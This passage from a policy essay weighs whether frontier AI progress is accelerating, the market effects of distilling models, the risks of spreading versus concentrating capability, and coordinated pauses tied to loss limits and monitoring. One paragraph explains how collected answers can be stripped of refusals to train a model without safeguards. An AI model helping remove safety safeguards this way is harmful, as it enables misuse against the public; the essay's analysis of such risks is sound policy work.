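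The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Two broad indices of capability show no matching break in trend. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the test sample is small and that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

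Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup was less clear.

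Even if the acceleration was real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used computing power it already had. That would produce a single sharp break in the trend, whereas a feedback loop should keep producing gains after the backlog runs out. We can't yet tell which explanation is right from a few models released within one year.

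Another comment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, uses Epoch's index to compare companies' progress. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic caught up, though it should have fallen further behind if OpenAI's lead had compounded. The index covers only models that the companies chose to release, so it can't rule out a growing private lead.

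### The case against concentration

Sokhansanj fears that developers could gain a new right over their models' answers. They could use it to keep lawful open models off the market, which would leave AI in the hands of the few companies with the most chips and user data. He wants the government to help developers catch people who use fake accounts or evade bans, but to leave the answers free for others to learn from.

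Supporters of stronger protection can reply that without it, a developer may stop selling its best models, which would leave outsiders worse off than if they could use the models but not copy them. This is a serious objection to relying on distillation to keep the market open. It is a weaker argument for the new right, because a foreign company that already uses false names may ignore the right too, and the leading developer would still have a reason to withhold its best models.

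Korinek and Vipra worry more broadly that if AI becomes able to do any intellectual work, the companies that control it could gain social and political power as well as profits. To weaken the feedback loop, they suggest requiring leading companies to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools. They also consider rules like those for electricity companies, which must treat similar customers alike.

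These remedies work by spreading capability, and some capabilities are dangerous to spread. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety concerns apply to sharing research and encouraging open models. A strict equal-access rule might also have prevented Anthropic from giving software makers a head start with Mythos Preview. A regulator could make an exception for security, but it would then have to judge when a developer was using security as an excuse.

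### The case against spread

More holders mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of n developers has an independent probability p of a serious leak or misuse in a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the chance is about 6% for three developers and 45% for thirty. The risks aren't actually independent, since one flaw in widely used software could expose many companies at once. A developer that publishes its weights also adds far more than one holder. The formula also leaves out how much damage each failure would do, and a failure at a company far ahead of the others could do the most.

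Distillation could spread a model's skills without its safeguards. Someone who collects the model's answers can throw away the refusals and train a new model on the rest. The new model's developer may add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can remove them. The risk of misuse therefore depends more on whether the developer publishes the weights than on whether the model learned from Claude or from its own practice.

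Sokhansanj replies that nobody has measured how much distillation adds to the danger. He wants CAISI to test whether it improves dangerous abilities, whether safeguards carry over to the student model, and whether open-weight models already give the same help. If open-weight models do, a crackdown on distillation would protect developers' sales more than the public. The tests are worth doing but would take time, and a government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

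A crowded frontier also makes it harder to slow down. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Two or three companies might keep such an agreement. If a dozen others were three months behind and hadn't signed, the leaders could pause for about three months before somebody passed them.

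With only a few developers, a pause could last longer, but outsiders would have to rely on those companies to say when it was safe to continue. The effect would also depend on what was limited. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to get more from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the pause to find better training methods, then move faster once it ended.
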